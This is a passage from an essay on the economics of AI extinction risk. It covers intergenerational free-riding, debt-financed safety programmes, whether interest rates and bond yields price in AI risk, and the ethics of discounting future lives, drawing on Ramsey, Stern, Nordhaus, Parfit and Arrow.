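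Nesje's model implies that this problem gets worse for more distant generations. Suppose a parent directs 60% of their concern for the next generation to their own children and spreads the rest over a very large number of other families, and their children do the same. Then only 36% (60% of 60%) of the parent's concern for the grandchildren's generation is for their own grandchildren. By the tenth generation the figure is 0.6%, so nearly all of the parent's concern for the distant future is for people whom billions of others could protect just as well.

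The resulting gap can be large even if people care only a little about strangers' descendants. Nesje estimates that adding concern for them equal to 10% of the altruism inferred from people's savings raises the appropriate weight on wellbeing a century from now by 34%. Adding 20% raises it by 81%.

Warr and Wright (1981) disagree about what this means for policy. In *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, they use a three-period model with the same kind of benevolence and find that governments should still judge projects at the market rate of interest, whether or not the paradox holds. Ordinary public investment for the next generation could add little, because families can respond by leaving their heirs less. But families can't offset a lower risk of extinction this way, so the objection seems weaker here.

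Even a perfect tax protects the unborn only as much as the living want. If people's concern for the future comes to $30 billion instead of $60 billion, they will let the deployment go ahead even if they cooperate perfectly. Marglin thought democratic governments should accept this result. He rejected as "authoritarian" the older view of the British economist Arthur Pigou, who had described the government as "trustee for unborn generations" with a duty to protect them from our impatience.

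The political philosopher John Rawls thought a majority's decision on this question deserved no special respect, and that the absence of the injured parties made it even more open to doubt. Broome (2025) adds in *Philosophy protects the climate* that even if we should derive values from people's preferences, it would be wrong to use the preferences of only some of those affected.

Pigou's position fits the argument about extinction better than Marglin's. If only the wishes of living people matter, the risk is no longer underpriced once they stop free-riding on each other, however little they then choose to spend on reducing it. Someone who thinks it would still be underpriced has to assume that the lives extinction would prevent matter whether or not anyone alive cares about them.

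### Sending later generations the bill

Future people can't send us money, but we can leave them less. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) illustrates this with two islands. Factories on Windward Island produce smog that blows onto Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would pay for cleaner air, but the wind is so strong that they can't send anything back. This looks like our relationship with later generations.

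Now suppose the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind. They can cut the smog a little and keep a few of the gifts, and both islands will be better off. We likewise leave later generations roads, cities and unused natural resources. We can therefore compensate ourselves for protecting them by leaving them slightly less of everything else.

Even a selfish generation could collect a payment from later ones, because lifetimes overlap. Young workers can pay higher pensions to the old and receive higher pensions themselves when they retire. If each generation does this, goods pass back one generation at a time and benefit people who died before the last contributors were born.

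Government bonds are another way to move resources from later people to earlier ones. Investors who buy the bonds put less money into ordinary projects such as shipbuilding, and the government spends what it borrows on protection, so later generations inherit fewer ships but a safer world. Broome and Foley point out that this is not literally borrowing from the future, because the people on both sides of every loan and repayment are alive at the same time.

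In the AI example, the living could pay the developer $40 billion and have the government borrow the remaining $60 billion. Suppose this eventually leaves later people $200 billion poorer because the borrowing displaces investment. They are still better off, since they avoid a loss of $500 billion. If the government borrows slightly more than $60 billion, it can make the developer and the living better off as well.

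Broome and Foley accept that the best outcome on climate change would require a sacrifice from us, and that paying polluters to stop leaves an injustice in place, just as paying someone to stop harming you every day would. They propose paying anyway because governments have refused for decades to make the sacrifice. Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, replies that their argument depends on assumptions we can challenge, and that acting on it could harm both present and future generations.

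The arrangement is also hard to call a bargain, because the Leeward Islanders cannot withhold payment when the smog comes back. The Windward Islanders pay themselves by keeping gifts, so they can keep the gifts and go on making smog. A government can likewise borrow at later taxpayers' expense and spend the money on tax cuts. Debt makes protection cheaper for a generation that already cares about its successors, but gives an indifferent one no reason to protect them.

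### When the debtors may never exist

If a government borrows to limit climate change, there will probably be people left to repay the loan, but extinction would leave no one. Suppose a government issues bonds to fund a safety programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. In the 10% of cases where humanity dies out anyway, there are no taxpayers to repay the bonds and no bondholders to be harmed by the default.

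Lenders will still want compensation for that risk, because they could have spent the money while they were alive. Ignoring ordinary interest, a lender who wants $100 on average will ask for a promise of about $111, compared with $125 at a 20% risk, so the programme makes lending slightly safer. Safety bonds also don't need to pay more than other government bonds of the same length, since extinction would make every bond, share and house equally useless.

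Broome and Foley want climate bonds to run for about 300 years, but lenders in existing markets regard 50 years as long-term and will lend for that long only to a borrower they expect to survive. A 50-year bond might be long enough for AI risk. If the danger comes in the next decade or two, many of the taxpayers who repay the bond will have been born after the danger has passed.

Most of these taxpayers, however, won't owe their existence to the programme. Humanity would survive in 80 cases out of 100 without it and in 90 with it, so in eight-ninths of the futures where anyone repays the debt, the protection was unnecessary. Insurance usually turns out to be unnecessary too, but these taxpayers could not refuse the policy or negotiate the premium.

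Even defining a fair premium is hard. Broome (2018) concedes in *Efficiency and Future Generations* that the usual economic theory of externalities fails when a policy changes who will exist and how many people will exist. Some people then exist in only one of the possible outcomes, so we cannot ask whether each person prefers the new one. Broome proposes a different test. A change is an improvement if at least one present person prefers it, no present person prefers to go without it, and later generations inherit resources at least as beneficial as those they would otherwise have had.

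For climate change, the condition about resources gives later people some protection, though Broome admits that they could all still end up worse off, for example because more of them share the same resources. For extinction, it gives them almost none. Broome's theory leaves out uncertainty, so suppose that humanity will certainly die out unless we act. Without action, later generations would inherit nothing, so leaving them even a single sack of rice would meet the condition. We could save humanity, use up nearly everything our descendants could have inherited, and still meet it. The condition also gives no weight to their existence, so saving them counts as an improvement only if someone alive now prefers it.

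People who already plan to leave something to their children have a reason to want a lower risk of extinction. Suppose a mother intends to leave $100,000 and thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone will be around to inherit it, so the expected value of her gift is $80,000. If she could give up $1,000 of it to raise the chance to 90%, the expected value would rise to $89,100. She can't buy that extra safety on her own, but a government could borrow to fund it on behalf of all the parents in its country. Its programme would also protect children in every other country, so each government has a reason to wait for another to borrow first.

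## What market prices and interest rates register about extinction

Prices can protect people who never take part in a negotiation. Suppose you own a house whose roof will start to leak in 15 years, and you plan to sell in five. You may well pay $10,000 to repair the roof anyway, because a buyer will pay more for a house with a sound one. That buyer may also sell before the 15 years are up, and will pay you more partly because the next buyer will also pay more for a sound roof. The repair may eventually protect children who were not yet born when you paid for it.

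The price of a lasting asset today includes what later owners will get out of it, which economists call capitalization. This gives even a selfish owner a reason to look after the asset for them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites research that estimates discount rates from 999-year housing contracts. Such estimates would make little sense if buyers ignored everything after their own deaths. If prices reflected extinction in the same way, it would hardly matter that unborn people can't bargain with AI developers.

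### Where the chain of buyers breaks

Market prices reflect some of the risk of extinction, because owners lose money when extinction becomes more likely. If a new AI system brings a 1% chance that everyone dies tomorrow, a $400,000 house should lose about $4,000 of its value, because there is a 1% chance that nobody will ever live in it or buy it again.

But a house price measures what people will pay for a house if they exist. The family in 2060 will pay for a dry bedroom, and their payment reaches you through the chain of owners. They will never pay anyone for their own existence, so no price today includes what their lives are worth to them. The $4,000 is also almost exactly the same whether humanity would otherwise last 500 years or 500,000, because at an interest rate of 5%, all the rent from year 500 onwards adds less than a cent to the price.

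Owners also can't profit much by reducing the risk. An owner who puts on a new roof keeps the gain in the house's price, but safer AI raises house prices everywhere a little, including for owners who paid nothing towards it.

An AI company's share value gives it only a weak reason for caution. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% risk of extinction costs its shareholders about $10 billion in expectation. They still expect to gain on their shares if the product that creates the risk would add $50 billion to the company's value provided humanity survives.

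### The Ramsey rule

Interest rates affect every long-term price, so they are a natural place to look for a broader record of extinction risk. Suppose you lend $1 for a year at a real (after-inflation) interest rate of r. How high must r be for the loan to be worthwhile?

You may give next year's wellbeing slightly less weight only because it comes later. This is pure time preference, ρ, and whether a government should share it is an ethical question. You may also not be alive next year, because each year there is a probability δ, the hazard rate, that humanity ends. Finally, you will probably be richer. If your consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar will benefit you less next year than it does now, and θ measures how fast that benefit falls as consumption rises. With θ = 2, someone who consumes 2% more gets about 4% less benefit from an extra dollar.

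The interest has to make up for all of this, so you will lend if

(1 + r)(1 − ρ)(1 − δ)(1 − θg) ≥ 1

If r is higher than it needs to be, people offer more loans and competition brings it down. If it is too low, borrowers have to offer more. The rate settles where the two sides are equal, and for small percentages that is approximately

r = ρ + δ + θg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. With ρ at 1%, θ at 2, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 5%, and $1 due in 50 years is worth about 8.7 cents today. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction raises r to 6% and lowers the value of that dollar to 5.4 cents. The lower value is sensible for a lender, since the chance that anyone will be alive to collect is only about 60%.

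Extinction risk makes markets give less weight to the future. A company would build a sea wall that returns 5.5% a year if the interest rate were 5%, but would cancel it if extinction risk raised the rate to 6%. Cancelling is reasonable if nobody can affect that risk. An AI developer can affect it, but the discounting rule treats the risk, δ, as fixed.

The interest rate also depends on the danger to people alive now, not on how many people could come later. Two hypothetical worlds each have eight billion people and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In the first, the survivors will have a trillion descendants. In the second, nobody can have children any more, but robots do the work those children would have done, so consumption grows just as fast. On the total view, extinction is far worse in the first world. But a lender who cares only about himself is equally impatient in both worlds and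 faces the same danger and growth, so the interest rate is 6% in both.

Interest rates in a world with future generations differ from those in a childless world only if living people care about the difference. A lender with grandchildren has a reason to save that nobody in the childless world has. He also has a reason to treat extinction as worse than his own death, because if only he dies, his grandchildren can still collect the loan. But even a trillion descendants affect the rate only to the extent that people like him change how much they save because of them.

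A larger future population doesn't reliably lower the interest rate. In the standard model, in which one household lives forever, population growth has no effect on the rate. Chow and colleagues note that when people care only imperfectly about their descendants, faster population growth raises the rate, so a future with more people in it is discounted more heavily.

### Reading AI risk from interest rates

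*AGI and the EMH* (2023), an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, proposed using long-term interest rates to gauge how much danger investors see to themselves from transformative AI. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the idea that prices already reflect the information investors have. Transformative AI would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it to make everyone rich have less reason to save now, because they will have plenty later, and people who expect it to kill everyone have no reason to save. Either expectation should raise long-term interest rates. Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so the three economists concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

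Rapid growth is predicted to raise interest rates enough to be hard to miss. In the benchmark case, with ρ at 1% and θ at 1, AI raises growth from 1% to 30% a year, and the interest rate rises from 2% to 31%.

The predicted effect of extinction risk on interest rates is much easier to overlook. Suppose investors accepted the 5% median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, treated all of it as extinction, and spread it evenly over the next 50 years. The risk would be about 0.1% a year, which would add about 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. Evan Hubinger's estimate, more than 10% within a decade, would add at least one percentage point to the rate on a ten-year loan.

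The ten-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, while the textbook values above give 5% without any extinction risk. The rule overshoots by more than three points even before accounting for AI. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect 30% growth soon, but they don't show whether investors believe the median AI researcher.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with data on 89 countries. Where possible, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which measure real rates directly. Elsewhere they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary ten-year rates, and they also corrected for the risk that governments default. They compared changes in expected growth with changes in real rates over periods of up to five years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point,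 the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average, with individual estimates from about 0.2 to 1.

That average is an estimate of θ. It implies an interest rate of about 17% if investors expected 30% growth, which would still be unmistakable. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates, so other factors explain most of the movement in rates.

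The economists say that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates, both in the 2023 paper and in a December 2024 abstract reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). The 2023 results mainly show a correlation, because the patent-data analysis meant to establish cause was still unfinished. The June 2026 version also finds that real rates rise with both expected and realized growth. Earlier researchers, who often used shorter-term rates, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

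All of this tests θg, the growth term. For δ, the paper relies on studies of people who learn about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, residents expected to live longer, saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies are good evidence that people plan less for years they don't expect to see. But a Malawian farmer who saves more because he expects to live to 65 is responding to his own life expectancy, and his saving doesn't depend on what happens to humanity in 2300.

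Evidence about shared danger is thinner. One study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found that people saved less where they thought nuclear war was more likely, but the pattern was only suggestive. Unlike extinction, a nuclear war would also probably leave survivors who could use their savings.

### Why the growth signal may be weak

The Ramsey rule above leaves out uncertainty about growth. People who don't know how fast the economy will grow save more in case it goes badly, and this lowers the interest rate. Under standard assumptions, the rule becomes

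r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²·Var(g)

where Var(g) is the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 points, the last term takes 2 points off the rate. That is twice what a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds, so investors could fear both extinction and an erratic economy and leave interest rates lower than before.

Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter built a model in which this kind of caution matters a great deal. They start from AI firms' investment plans and work out what growth would justify the spending. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, growth in their model rises from 2% to 7%, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. The simple rule with θ = 2 predicts a rise of ten percentage points. Their model covers AI's benefits but not its dangers.

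*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) identifies another difficulty. The effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on what the growth lets people buy. If AI gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. If it gives them new things to buy, such as a treatment for ageing, a dollar in 2050 may be worth as much to them as a dollar now, and they will want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that this second kind of growth would not change interest rates, but point out that the prospect of extinction would still raise them, so a high rate would be a clearer warning of extinction.

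### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it makes sense to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the yields on US government bonds, which are the yearly returns buyers get at current prices. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

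The two economists followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. The windows overlap, especially in 2025, so they used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times on dates drawn at random within each calendar year.

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release. For a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, a fall of 0.1 points raises the price by about 3%. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access to new models.

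Andrews and Farboodi also grouped the releases by whether they suggested faster or slower AI progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group. Around the second, they changed less, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The result for all 30 releases together is less secure. It is statistically significant over three weeks on either side of a release, but not over six weeks once the economists correct for the number of bonds they tested. The result for the 17 faster releases remains significant after that correction over both periods, at least in the comparison with random dates. It also keeps the same direction when the economists leave out any one, two or three releases, or control for economic surprises, stock market volatility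 and the tone of the news.

If investors thought that more capable AI made extinction more likely, faster progress should have raised yields, but yields fell. In the simplest model, with θ at 2, the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or cut both by smaller amounts. The second figure is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by θ.

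An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs money. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls these "doom" and "bliss" and shows that bond prices can't distinguish them, because a bond payment is worthless to its owner in both.

Taken literally, the explanation based on extreme outcomes is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability of doom or bliss would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher. At that rate, the chance of one or the other within 30 years is nearly 60%. Investors would have had to think in 2022 that doom or bliss was more likely than not in that time, and then change their minds as AI got better.

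The study also runs a more direct test by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the prices shifted around the releases, especially for long-term bonds, so something other than the probability of doom or bliss must have changed too.

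Several other explanations don't involve extinction. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI profits go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their gains and lend them at low interest rates. Howard Kung and colleagues propose that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't move around the releases, which counts against this last explanation.

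None of these explains why yields fell on good news about AI progress but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't very bad. Even around the 13 slower releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by half a point on average, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. They don't think their data can show which explanation is right.

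### Traders who ignore extinction

Perhaps traders don't think about extinction. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates won't move if nobody sees an extinction coming. Rates would move if financial traders saw it coming, even if ordinary savers did not, but traders have unusually little reason to study this question.

Markets are good at predicting bankruptcies because traders who predict them correctly make money, and investors then give those traders more money to manage. A bet on extinction can pay only if other traders become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. For example, if the rate on a 50-year loan repaid in one sum at the end rises from 5% to 6%, the loan loses nearly 40% of its value, and someone who bet against it makes a large profit. But that profit depends on what other traders come to believe, so a trader who is right about AI can still lose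 the bet if nobody else worries until just before extinction.

Ordinary people who fear extinction could in principle borrow heavily and spend the money before it happens, but critics of the original essay doubted that many would. People who see a 10% chance of extinction this decade would still, by their own estimate, have a 90% chance of having to repay the loan. The sensible response is therefore to save a little less, and many people wouldn't bother to change anything.

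The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the nearest thing to a historical test. Burdekin and Siklos concluded from daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of the crisis leading to nuclear war. But another study found that shares in American companies fell further if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Traders could evidently take nuclear weapons into account when the damage would be worse for some companies than others, but they couldn't make that comparison for extinction, which would leave every company worthless.

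The bond study makes it hard to argue that investors ignore AI, but they may be thinking about wages, profits or government debt rather than extinction. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect even the growth that Silicon Valley expects.

Better-informed traders would not fix the underpricing. If they all came to believe in a 1% yearly risk, long-term rates would rise by about a percentage point, and AI developers would pay more to borrow for a new data centre. AI safety laboratories and companies building sea walls would also pay more, because the higher rate applies to every borrower, whatever the project does to the risk.

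## How a constant discount rate shrinks distant generations

A government can count later generations directly, even though they take no part in markets. It lists a policy's costs and benefits year by year, including the years after everyone now alive has died, and adds them up. Before adding them, however, it usually marks down each benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At a discount rate of r, a benefit t years away has a present weight of

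1 / (1 + r)^t

This is the weight of one unit of benefit at four rates:

| Discount rate | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/1,045 |
| 3% | 1/4.4 | 1/19 | 1/369 | 1/2.6 million |
| 5% | 1/11 | 1/132 | 1/17,300 | 1/39 billion |
| 7% | 1/29 | 1/868 | 1/753,000 | 1/490 trillion |

The choice of rate matters more the further ahead we look. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% makes a benefit in 50 years count for less than half as much, and a benefit in 500 years count for 15,000 times less.

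Applied to lives, a 3% annual discount rate gives a life in 100 years about a twentieth of the weight of a life now. At 5%, one life now outweighs 39 billion lives in 500 years. In his Giblin lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh pointed out that a 5% rate also makes Christopher Columbus's life count for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today. He accepts rates of 3% to 5% for comparing incomes, but not for valuing the survival of later generations.

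At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only 20 times as much as one year, and the first century accounts for more than 99% of that value. A government could therefore accept the total view and still give almost no weight to anyone living after 2126.

### Money and lives

There are good reasons to discount money. If you invest $1 million at 5%, it grows to about $131 million in 100 years, so spending $1 million now on a project that gives people in 2126 only $50 million is a poor way to help them. People in 2126 will probably also be richer than we are, so an extra dollar will do less for them. But a life saved in 2026 doesn't grow into 131 lives by 2126, and a rich person has as much to lose by dying as a poor one.

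Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) distinguished discounting money from discounting wellbeing. If you can lend at 5%, you should be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 next year. You may still care as much about next year's wellbeing as about this year's, because your spending may change so that an extra pound matters less to you then.

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that will save one life in 2126. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. They get this figure by dividing what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death by the size of the cut. Discounted at 5% a year, $10 million in 2126 is worth $76,000 today, so the regulator rejects the rule if it costs more than that.

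The mistake is to value a life in 2126 at $10 million, which is what people pay at 2026 incomes. Growth accounted for four points of the 5% rate in the earlier example because it made an extra dollar mean 4% less to people each year. If a dollar means less to them, they will also give up more dollars for the same safety, about 4% more each year. By 2126 the value of a statistical life will be about $505 million, which is worth $3.8 million today. The two effects of growth nearly cancel, leaving the life worth about what it would be if $10 million were discounted at 1% a year. People's willingness to pay may not rise that fast. If it rises by only 2% a year, in line with incomes, the life is worth about $550,000 today, which is still seven times the regulator's figure.

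The usual reply is that governments have to trade lives against money, so both need the same discount rate. Suppose it always costs $10 million to save a life, and a government that earns 5% on its investments does not discount lives. With $10 million, it can save one person now or invest the money and save 11 people in 2076. In 2076 it has the same reason to wait again, so it never saves anyone.

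This is a real problem for a health ministry, though only if somebody leaves the money invested for 50 years and then spends it on saving lives. It applies much less to extinction, because the fund can save 11 people in 2076 only if humanity still exists, and nobody can wait until 2076 to prevent an extinction that would happen in 2035.

Governments don't always discount future lives. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow noted that rules on nuclear waste require that the chance of a leak over 10,000 years be very small. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death 300 years from now would count for less than a two-millionth of a death today, so such rules make sense only if regulators hardly discount at all.

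### Does later wellbeing matter less?

Once growth cancels out, the remaining discount on a life consists of pure time preference and the hazard rate. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected pure time preference because the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness "from the universal point of view". He allowed, however, that we are less certain how our actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the passage in which he makes both points.

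Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". He was less strict in a talk to friends at Cambridge, which Arrow quotes. He told them that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against pure time preference in 1992. Hilary Greaves illustrates one of Cowen's arguments in *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017). In her example, Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else's wellbeing would change. The later life seems the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. But if we discount wellbeing at 3% a year and the later life starts 100 years after the earlier one, the later life has to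 be 19 times as good to count as much.

Pure time preference also has awkward implications for the past. If the same discount rate extends backward, so that earlier lives count for more, a death in 1526 was far worse than a death today. If it applies only to the future, a government can predict that it will regret its choices. Suppose that in 2026 it can save either one person in 2126 or two people in 2146. With a 5% discount rate, it saves the one. In 2146, when both dates count equally, it will wish it had saved the two, even though it has learned nothing new. Greaves thinks such regret is arguably less serious than making a plan you know you will abandon.

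In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern compare two lives that are identical except for their dates of birth. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the life that starts 35 years later counts half as much. They regard this as discrimination by date of birth, and it is hard to see what could justify it.

### Stern against Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern, who co-wrote that comparison, had earlier reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. He set pure time preference at zero, then added 0.1% a year for the chance that something other than climate change would end humanity and 1.3% for growth, which gave a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used about 5%. To prevent $1 million of climate damage in 100 years, it is worth spending up to $249,000 today at Stern's rate and up to $7,600 at Nordhaus's.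 Stern called for immediate, widespread cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus preferred to increase them gradually. According to Greaves, the difference in discount rates explains almost all of this disagreement.

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes market prices and ethics as the two dominant starting points for choosing a discount rate. Nordhaus started from market prices, arguing that anyone can observe the return on investment and citing figures of around 6%. He accused Stern of inconsistency. Under Stern's growth assumptions, even a 4% return implies a pure time preference rate of 2.7%.

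But observed returns show how people invest, and a government still has to decide how it ought to treat people who haven't been born. It also has to choose which return to use. Arrow points out that short-term US Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, earned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

For lives, the relevant rate is pure time preference, which Stern set at 0.1% a year and Nordhaus set at 3% in 1994. A life 500 years from now keeps about 61% of its weight at 0.1%, but only one part in 2.6 million at 3%. The table below applies several rates to the earlier comparison between a 20-year catastrophe and the loss of humanity's next 10,000 years.

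| Yearly discount on wellbeing | Loss from the catastrophe | Loss from extinction | Extinction is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 100,000 | 101 |
| 1% | 902 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 3% | 744 | 3,333 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 623 | 2,000 | 3.2 |

The discount rate has little effect on the estimated loss from a catastrophe that is over in 20 years. However, a 3% rate removes more than 99% of the estimated loss from extinction, because most of that loss falls on distant generations. Extinction then looks like a somewhat longer catastrophe.

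### Voters and families

Nordhaus also thought that Stern was imposing his own ethics on everyone else. He argued that people show how much they care about the future through their saving and investing, and that a democratic government should respect that. This argument depends partly on whether a government should act only for its present voters, as the earlier dispute between Marglin and Pigou showed.

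Greaves reports two replies from Cowen and Parfit that apply even if a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences. Someone who would rather have a holiday at 30 than at 70 is discounting his own later life, which is no evidence of how much other people's lives should count. An economist who argues that governments should use a lower rate is contributing to democratic debate, and voters can still reject the argument.

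People's reported preferences don't support a constant rate either. In a 1994 survey that Arrow cites, people gave benefits 100 years away only slightly more weight than benefits 200 years away. At a constant 5%, the nearer benefits would count 132 times as much.

A stronger defence of discounting appeals to special ties. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps each generation may favour itself and its children over people in 2500. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected such reasons.

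One of Parfit's two objections is that special ties don't excuse grave harm. A parent may pay for their own child's education rather than a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger's well to raise the money. This principle protects people who will exist whatever we do. It less clearly protects those whom extinction would prevent from existing, since they may not be victims.

Parfit's other objection is that the weight we give to later people should stop falling once they are as distant from us as strangers. Suppose a man gives a living stranger a hundredth of the weight he gives his own child. At a discount rate of 5% a year, anyone living more than about 94 years from now counts for less than that stranger, and the weight keeps falling. Special ties can justify a large discount for people outside our families, but not a further discount for every additional century.

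Arrow supposes that each generation favours itself and treats all later ones alike. Each generation decides how much to leave to the next, knowing that the next will also favour itself when deciding how much to pass on. The result looks roughly as if everyone had applied a constant discount rate. But Arrow assumes that a generation can reverse earlier investments, for example by spending the money it inherits, and he sets irreversible ones aside. His argument therefore doesn't cover extinction, which no later generation could undo.

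### How much saving equal treatment demands

The most influential defence of pure time preference is that without it we would have to save an absurd amount. In one of Ramsey's illustrations, a family with an income of £500 a year ought to save about £300. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

In a simple economy where investment always earns a return of μ, the best share of income to save is

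s = (μ − ρ) / (θμ)

where ρ is pure time preference and θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is zero, the share is 1/θ whatever the return. With θ at 1.5, which Arrow considered the top of the plausible range, people should save two-thirds of their income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out what climate economists' own values imply when the return is 5%. The answer is 40% of income for Nordhaus's 1994 values and 98% for Stern's.

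Arrow thought that saving two-thirds of income would put an unacceptable strain on the present generation, and concluded that pure time preference must be positive. He tentatively put it at about 1% a year. At that rate, a life 500 years from now counts for 1/145 as much as a life today. That is about 270 million times the weight it gets at 5%.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a more abstract argument. Suppose humanity will last forever, and the first generation can give up some income to provide a tiny benefit in every later year. If all generations count equally, the sacrifice is worthwhile however large it is, because infinitely many people benefit. Koopmans and others proved more generally that no numerical ranking of endless futures can treat all generations alike while also counting every improvement and never jumping when wellbeing changes only slightly.

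This proof doesn't justify a rate of 3%, since any rate above zero avoids the problem. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Greaves cites, remarked that the rate could be arbitrarily small. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid the problem without any pure time preference. Humanity will probably end one day, and if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be, then the expected total of their wellbeing is also finite, so a planner can calculate it while counting everyone equally.

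The saving argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the model. With θ at 3, the best saving rate falls from two-thirds to one-third, and expecting faster technical progress may lower it too. Cowen and Parfit also point out that valuing later wellbeing as much as our own doesn't oblige us to maximize the total. If saving two-thirds of our income is too much to ask, we can limit the sacrifice and still accept that later lives matter as much as ours.

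The 98% figure also assumes that every extra dollar earns 5%, however much people have already saved. Returns on AI safety work fall as spending grows, because there are only so many useful experiments and people able to run them. Treating generations equally could therefore justify a lot of spending on safety without taking most of anyone's income. But a long delay to AI might deprive living people of cures and many years of life.

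### Discounting for extinction itself

Sidgwick's remark that later people may not exist justifies a different kind of discount. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a dam, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that an unstoppable asteroid will destroy humanity. The chance that anyone will be around to use the dam in 2126 is about 90%, so it makes sense to give the benefits in that year 90% of their full weight, even though people in 2126 matter as much as we do if they exist.

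Chichilnisky and colleagues recommend this rule, and *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a similar one against objections from Parfit and John Broome. The rule usually produces lower discount rates than those based on markets.

However, a constant hazard rate is a strong assumption about the distant future. Suppose the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 6, roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. If every later century is just as dangerous, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 80 million. If the danger passes after the first century, that chance is 5 in 6.

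Treating the hazard rate as fixed is circular when the policy in question would change it. Suppose a rule on AI would permanently lower the hazard rate from 1% to 0.5% a year without otherwise changing people's lives. If the government discounts at 1% with or without the rule, the rule appears worthless, because every year is as good as before and has the same weight. The whole benefit comes from the change in the weights, which the government ignores by keeping the rate fixed.

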